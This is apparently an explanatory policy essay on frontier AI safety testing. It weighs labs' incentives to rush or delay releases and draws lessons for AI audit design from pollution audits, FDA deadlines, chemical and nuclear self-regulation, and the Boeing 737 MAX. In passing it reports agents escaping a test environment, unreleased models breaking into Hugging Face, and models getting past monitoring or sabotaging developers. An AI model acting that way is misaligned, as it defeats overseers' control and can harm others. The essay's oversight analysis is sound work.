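Many more employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). On the first day, 1,134 people signed, all of them at companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By 2 August the number had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

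The letter is weaker evidence about testing than its length suggests, because it concerns a future slowdown and contains no accusation that any company cut a test short. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it, so not all the signatories were employees defying their bosses. OpenAI supported the letter's aim in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but said it would be needed "at some point in the future". The eight people who spoke to the Financial Times gave better evidence on whether companies shortened tests than the letter's 1,324 signatories, because they described particular tests that they knew about.

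The signatures still matter because Amodei and Pachocki, who have more power than almost anyone to delay a frontier model, said publicly that their industry needs help to slow down. They may believe that a company acting alone would only lose its place, as in the two-company example. But asking the government for tools requires a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product, so their signatures don't show how much either man would give up.

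### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026. The prospectus had to describe anything that might seriously harm the business, and 93 of its 335 pages deal with such risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One risk is that Anthropic's models may develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Mills points to a tension between this warning and Anthropic's statement to investors that its success depends on having the best models.

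The State of AI argues that such statements in Anthropic's prospectus deserve more trust than the company's earlier warnings. Talking about danger used to help Anthropic stand out from its rivals, whereas it can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. This is partly right, but lawyers also list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, because shareholders find it hard to sue over a disclosed risk. A warning that safety work "may" delay a product is therefore poor evidence that safety work has ever delayed one.

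Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new base model, the raw model from which it makes its products, by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). It warned investors that such measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and limit its revenue. This may be the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced soon afterwards, or a separate one. Theft would also hurt Anthropic commercially, since a thief could sell or use the model without paying for its training, so business interest could explain the delay just as well as concern for the public.

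In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Sharma, who advises on international AI standards, proposes a test for any company that promises to put safety first. Before approving a launch, the finance chief would work out what would happen if it were delayed by 90 days. The board would see which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe its customers, and how much pay executives would lose. Sharma also wants anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release.

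Anthropic could survive a 90-day delay. Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand. If a new model would have raised its $17 billion of quarterly revenue by 5%, the delay would cost $850 million, less than 1% of the money it had on hand. Its longer-term commitments are more worrying, because it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and Mills notes that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic made those promises expecting fast growth, so a series of delays would be much harder to bear than one.

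Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from impatient shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against its public mission and the interests of the people it affects. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally choose most of the board. Investors who object to a delay can therefore do little except sell their shares. Selling can still hurt the company by lowering its share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

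The same structure makes it hard for investors to insist on safety. Sharma points out that outside shareholders can enforce the terms of the trust only if they have held at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year. At a company this size, that stake could cost tens of billions of dollars.

Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to look for signs that stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models. Investors may approve of the safeguards or decide to pay less for the shares.

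A pause would also put far more money at risk in 2026 than when Anthropic first published its promise to pause, in September 2023. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* puts the company's value at about $4 billion at that time. By May 2026, Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $965 billion. A pause that put 1% of the company's value at risk would have put $40 million at risk in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic dropped the promise in the same month it closed a $30 billion funding round. The article finds the company's reasoning sound and calls this worrying, because the promise disappeared without anyone having to act in bad faith.

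### Cases that nobody hears about

Companies themselves announced almost every case of restraint in the table, while most of the evidence that they hurried came from people who spoke to reporters without permission. Companies have reason to mention a delay for safety because it is good publicity, but a shortened test becomes public only if someone is willing to risk their career to reveal it.

Uneven disclosure can badly distort the public count of delayed and rushed releases. For example, out of 100 launches, companies might delay ten for safety and rush the tests for 20. If they announced eight of the delays and leaks revealed two of the rushed tests, the public would count four times as many cases of restraint as of haste, although haste was twice as common. If a company disliked discussing its delays and had many talkative employees, the count would instead overstate haste.

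The number of leaks also varies by company. Most reports of rushed testing are about OpenAI, perhaps because it tests too quickly or because more of its staff talk to journalists. But Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Jen Gennai, who led Google's reviews of AI ethics, had overruled staff who thought the Bard chatbot was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed the decision to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Developers that get less press attention could rush their tests without the public finding out.

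Models that a company quietly abandons are the hardest cases to count. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its largest model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. If a company dropped a model because it failed a safety test, outsiders might likewise see only that the model had not been released. The company might prefer them to blame engineering problems, since admitting the danger could lead regulators to intervene. It might also keep using the model internally, where the model could still do harm.

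Securities filings can reveal some of these decisions, because a company may be taken to court for inventing a safety delay to impress investors or hiding one that damaged the business. So far this applies mainly to Anthropic, because OpenAI has postponed its own share sale, and a delay of one model may be too small a part of Google's or Meta's business to report.

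## Evidence from drugs, aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and pollution audits

AI companies have released too few frontier models, and disclosed too little about them, for anyone to measure how audits, deadlines or penalties affect testing. Other industries have longer records. Researchers have compared hundreds of factories and drug approvals, and congressional investigators have read internal files related to two air crashes. This evidence applies to AI to the extent that the conditions are similar.

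| Industry | Common tests | Pace of change | Number of firms | Visible accidents | Government power in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories in Gujarat, India | A numerical limit for each pollutant | Slow | Hundreds | Few, since pollution has to be measured | Fines, closure, loss of electricity |
| US prescription drugs | Clinical trials | Years per drug | Dozens | Side effects may take years to appear | No sale without approval |
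| US chemicals | Codes of good practice | Slow | Over a thousand | Explosions, but not slow pollution | Environmental law |
| US nuclear power | Detailed operating standards | Plants run for decades | A few dozen | Yes | Orders to shut down |
| Large airliners | Certification rules | Years per model | Mainly two | Yes | No flights without a certificate |
| Frontier AI | Few | Months per model | About ten | Some break-ins, but misuse may be hard to trace | Recall in the EU, export controls and lawsuits in the US |

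### Auditors that factories did not choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The court that created the scheme foresaw that auditors hired by the factories they inspect would have a conflict of interest, so the scheme includes safeguards. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm may serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can ban an auditor who files false reports.

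These precautions failed. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent technicians measure the same pollutants soon after the auditors had. Auditors reported only 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke above the legal limit, while the technicians found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of these readings just under the limit, compared with 19% for the technicians. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the law. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost the auditor around 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

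Duflo and colleagues then ran an experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the terms of the audit:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Technicians rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

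False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new terms. Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms at once reported more pollution where the new terms applied, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. The improvement was incomplete, because auditors under the new terms still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, while the technicians found 14% there.

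About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the group with the new terms than in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

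Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator punishes. It keeps its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so honest reports gave those factories the most reason to pollute less. These penalties are severe. In the year before the experiment, about one factory in ten had its water or electricity cut off.

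The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the group received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because a higher fee does little if a factory can still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor assigned at random will still cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

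The auditors that AI companies promised to hire under the White House accord will start on terms much like those Gujarat's auditors used to have, since each company picks and pays its own. They may behave better than Gujarat's auditors did. METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, and its reputation matters more to it than any single contract. But Gujarat's auditors also risked losing their certificates, and they seem to have cared more about getting the next year's business.

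Copying the new terms would be harder in AI because only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Random assignment would also separate companies from testers who already know their filters and so find subtler flaws. A company could keep its evaluator for most of the work and have an outside body assign a second one to repeat part of it.

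That second evaluator would have to repeat more than 20% of the tests. If each visit in Gujarat had an independent one-in-five chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsified ten visits had an 89% chance that technicians would recheck at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator who audited three launches a year and falsified all three would face a 49% chance. Rechecking half of the launches would raise that chance to 88%.

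Rechecks also need something definite to compare. A technician who measures 200 milligrams where the auditor recorded 140 has caught an error, but two evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a company's controls "work as intended". Rechecking therefore suits scored tests, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, much better than judgements about whether a model would sabotage its developer.

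### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Patients and drug companies complained for years that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was too slow. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It had to finish nine in ten reviews within six months for drugs that promised a significant advance, and within 12 months for the rest. After 1997 the 12-month deadline became ten months. If the agency missed these targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

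In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce their numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in the agency's drug centre, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs receive approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

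Carpenter admitted some of the errors the FDA had found but replied that the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. His corrected figures cover approvals from 1993 to 2005. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reported that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's most serious label warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction narrowed the gap but did not close it. The corrected percentages are based on small numbers, about 13 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 others. Only 28% of the approvals in the corrected data fell near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two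 sides classified approvals differently.

A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first checked whether the deadlines changed when the agency decided, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For the important drugs with a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth.

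Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs approved after the deadlines began. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new serious warning were 3.27 times those for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. If 5% of other drugs received such a warning, about 15% of the deadline approvals would have. They suspect that the harm arises in the last stage of a review, when officials run out of time to settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks.

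Drugs were not assigned to the deadline at random, so the same pattern could appear even if haste did no harm. A difficult drug may take longer to review and also turn out to be more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease each drug treated, its novelty and the company's experience, but they could not measure everything that worried reviewers. They also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm overall, since patients get useful drugs sooner.

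Testers in the American government's 30-day review of covered AI models face a harsher deadline than the FDA did. If the FDA missed a deadline, it lost money but the drug stayed off the market, whereas an AI developer does not have to wait for the testers to finish before releasing its model.

A better rule would set a minimum testing period instead of a maximum. The period would start when testers receive the model version and access they need, and they could extend it if they find something serious and have not finished investigating it. Testers should not lose funding for using the extension, because that pressure made the FDA hurry. With no upper limit, officials could hold a model back for months without deciding anything, so a second extension could require approval from someone outside the testing body.

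The drug studies also suggest a way to check an AI review scheme once it is running. If many reviews end on the last permitted day, and testers or attackers later find more flaws in those models than in others, the review period is probably too short. Researchers could check this without seeing any confidential tests, as long as the government published the review dates. But Carpenter and colleagues had 15 years of drug approvals, and it might take about as long to collect a comparable sample of AI reviews because frontier companies release so few models.

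### Responsible Care without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme in which member companies promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. For more than a decade, nobody from outside certified that companies were following the codes, and the programme had no penalties for breaking them.

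Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the sample contained 1,500 chemical companies and that the analysis accounted for plant size and products. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, even when a powerful association supports it.

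One member company, Georgia-Pacific, still told the newspaper that it believed in the programme's goals. It may have kept to them, since some members could have been careful even though members progressed more slowly on average. Companies also chose whether to join, so the slower progress may reflect which companies wanted the association's protection rather than any effect of the programme.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) gives three reasons why self-regulation programmes struggle. The first is free riding, where a company that stays outside benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. The second is adverse selection, where the worst polluters are the keenest to join because they have the most to gain from the label. The third is moral hazard, where a company may relax its efforts once it has the label.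 All three can happen in AI. For example, a developer that signs a pledge at the White House gets publicity that day, before it has tested anything.

The association later made compliance mandatory and brought in outside auditors, with third-party certification from 2002. Basta, writing in a chemical-industry magazine, called this evolution remarkable and thought it put the industry ahead of other manufacturers. But Basta was judging the rules rather than their effects, and certification could have either reduced pollution or produced unreliable audits like those Gujarat's factories used to buy. Finding out which happened would require emissions and accident figures from before and after 2002, for both members and non-members.

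The chemical industry's experience is a warning about AI pledges that add no penalty, such as the Seoul commitments. It is weaker evidence of how pledges work under public attention, because the industry's thousands of plants rarely make the news, while reporters soon noticed that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. But a shortened biological test is as hard for outsiders to detect as a slow chemical leak into a river.

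### Where INPO and FINRA get their power

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 led American utilities to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years. World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that some 13,000 experts had taken part in these inspections. Membership is voluntary, yet every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. In an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Ho Nieh, chair of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

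The utilities pay for INPO, and their chief executives sit on its board. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that these chief executives expect INPO to be demanding. This arrangement resembles the conflict of interest that ruined Gujarat's audits, except that a nuclear plant cannot dismiss INPO and hire a milder inspector. INPO's income also comes from the whole industry, so it can offend one member without going out of business. Who picks the inspector seems to matter more than who pays.

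James Ellis, who used to run INPO, says it can press a member through tough language, numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates. If a plant does not improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Its pressure can lead to a change of executives or a shutdown, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. INPO took time to acquire this authority. Some members challenged it in its first five years, and the industry's senior executives responded by strengthening INPO.

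INPO is backed by a regulator, the NRC, that can close a plant. The NRC relies on INPO for some of its own work, particularly the oversight of training. A utility that ignored INPO would therefore draw the attention of officials with legal power, and would probably pay more for insurance. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the commission's co-chairman said the body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

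INPO's effect on nuclear safety is harder to measure. The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, and Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and because every utility joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

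Nuclear operators also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They believed that one accident anywhere could end the business for all of them, and most were local monopolies when INPO began, so sharing a safety lesson didn't lose them customers. Good practice also saved them money. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. An AI company, by contrast, delays its income when it tests for longer, and a rival's accident might just as easily bring it customers as bring regulation on everyone.

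INPO is now finding out how well its model works with companies more like AI developers. Of nine companies in a government programme to get new reactor designs running quickly, only one has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others told Camacho it was too early to commit because the NRC had not decided how it would oversee small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said newcomers tend to question anything that does not directly help them make money. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, and Nieh has defended the plan by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. A government that cuts inspections because self-regulation works weakens one of the reasons members obey the self-regulator.

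FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, relies much less on goodwill than INPO does. Most brokers must belong to it, so a firm it expels loses its business and a person it bars has to leave the trade. INPO lacks this power. FINRA's members have some protection against unfair treatment, because the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments, and a broker who loses there can go to a federal court.

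Strong penalties do not help with misconduct that inspectors never look at. Examiners from FINRA and its predecessor visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment-advice business that FINRA said it had no authority over. A body that inspected only AI models on sale would similarly miss problems with unreleased models, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

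The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start with voluntary membership and no regulator behind it that could shut a developer down. Insurers could partly fill this gap by charging badly graded developers more, as they do with nuclear plants, though mostly for harms that a customer or a court could attribute to the company. The European Commission, which can already order a recall, might also give the body some authority. If the Commission treated a bad grade as a reason to open an inquiry, even an American company would have to take the grade seriously.

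### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017 after letting Boeing do much of the checking.

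The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to confirm, on its behalf, that a design meets the rules. The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated this arrangement for 18 months and reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that it created inherent conflicts of interest. In 2016, one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, the two problems at the centre of both 737 MAX crashes. The employee did not report the concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

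Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus, and the investigators found that it tried hard to cut costs and stay on schedule. It did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed with a plan to describe the system as part of an older function, again to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing withheld the result from the FAA and airlines, and no rule required the company to disclose it.

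FAA officials contributed to the failure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on several of its designs. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% did not believe that anyone would address safety concerns.

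Other inquiries were less critical of delegation. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. Manufacturers employ far more specialists than the FAA does, and the same system certified many aircraft with excellent safety records. Congress kept delegation in a law passed that December, but the law gave the FAA more control over which manufacturer employees act on its behalf, set penalties for supervisors who pressure those employees, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

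AI companies have more freedom than Boeing had, because no agency delegated the testing to them or has to approve the result. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and Boeing gained by presenting new features as small changes. An AI company has the same reason to decide that a new model is not "significantly more capable" than the last. Under Anthropic's policy, that decision means the company doesn't have to publish a separate analysis. An outside evaluator should make the decision, or at least see the evidence for it before launch.

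The Boeing representative's unheeded warning is relevant to the evaluators who now work inside AI companies, and even more so to the companies' own testers. A tester who finds something alarming should be required, not just permitted, to tell someone outside the company. The rule should cover particular results, such as a model that gets past its monitoring or a jailbreak that works on many weapons questions, so that a manager cannot argue that the finding was too uncertain to report.

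Harm caused by an AI model may always be harder to trace than a plane crash. After two similar crashes within five months, with flight recorders to explain them, governments grounded the aircraft within days of the second. If a model helped someone make a weapon, investigators might not learn which model it was, or that the attacker had used one at all. AI companies cannot count on accidents to expose their mistakes, so they have to find more of them before release. A minimum set of tests can be met in full and still miss a critical fault, since Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft's certification had followed the rules. Regulators would need to revise the tests often, but a frontier company may release several models in the time it takes to change a rule.

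### How audits and penalties combine

The Gujarat figures allow an estimate of how many more violations a better audit reveals. In the comparison group, about 44% of readings actually broke the limit, and auditors hid violations in about 29% of all readings, so they revealed roughly a third of the violations. By the same calculation, auditors at the factories with the new terms revealed about 86%.

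In the earlier example of two AI companies, each would keep running the long test only if it expected to lose at least $10 million by skipping it. If audits revealed 35% of skipped tests, the penalty would have to be about $29 million. If they revealed 86%, $12 million would be enough. The smaller penalty would be easier to pass into law and less ruinous for a company that makes an honest mistake.

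Illinois is well placed to use this evidence because its law provides for both audits and fines. The legislature could have developers pay a fixed fee into a state fund instead of hiring their own auditors. An official would choose each developer's auditor from a list of qualified organisations that do no other business with that developer. The fee would have to cover the full cost of the work, or the auditors would skimp on it, as Gujarat's did. A second organisation could repeat some of the scored tests, without the first knowing which ones.

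A common set of tests and a minimum period before release would do more, but no state has adopted either. Changing who picks and pays the auditor is a smaller step, but it is the only measure discussed here that researchers have tested in a randomised experiment.
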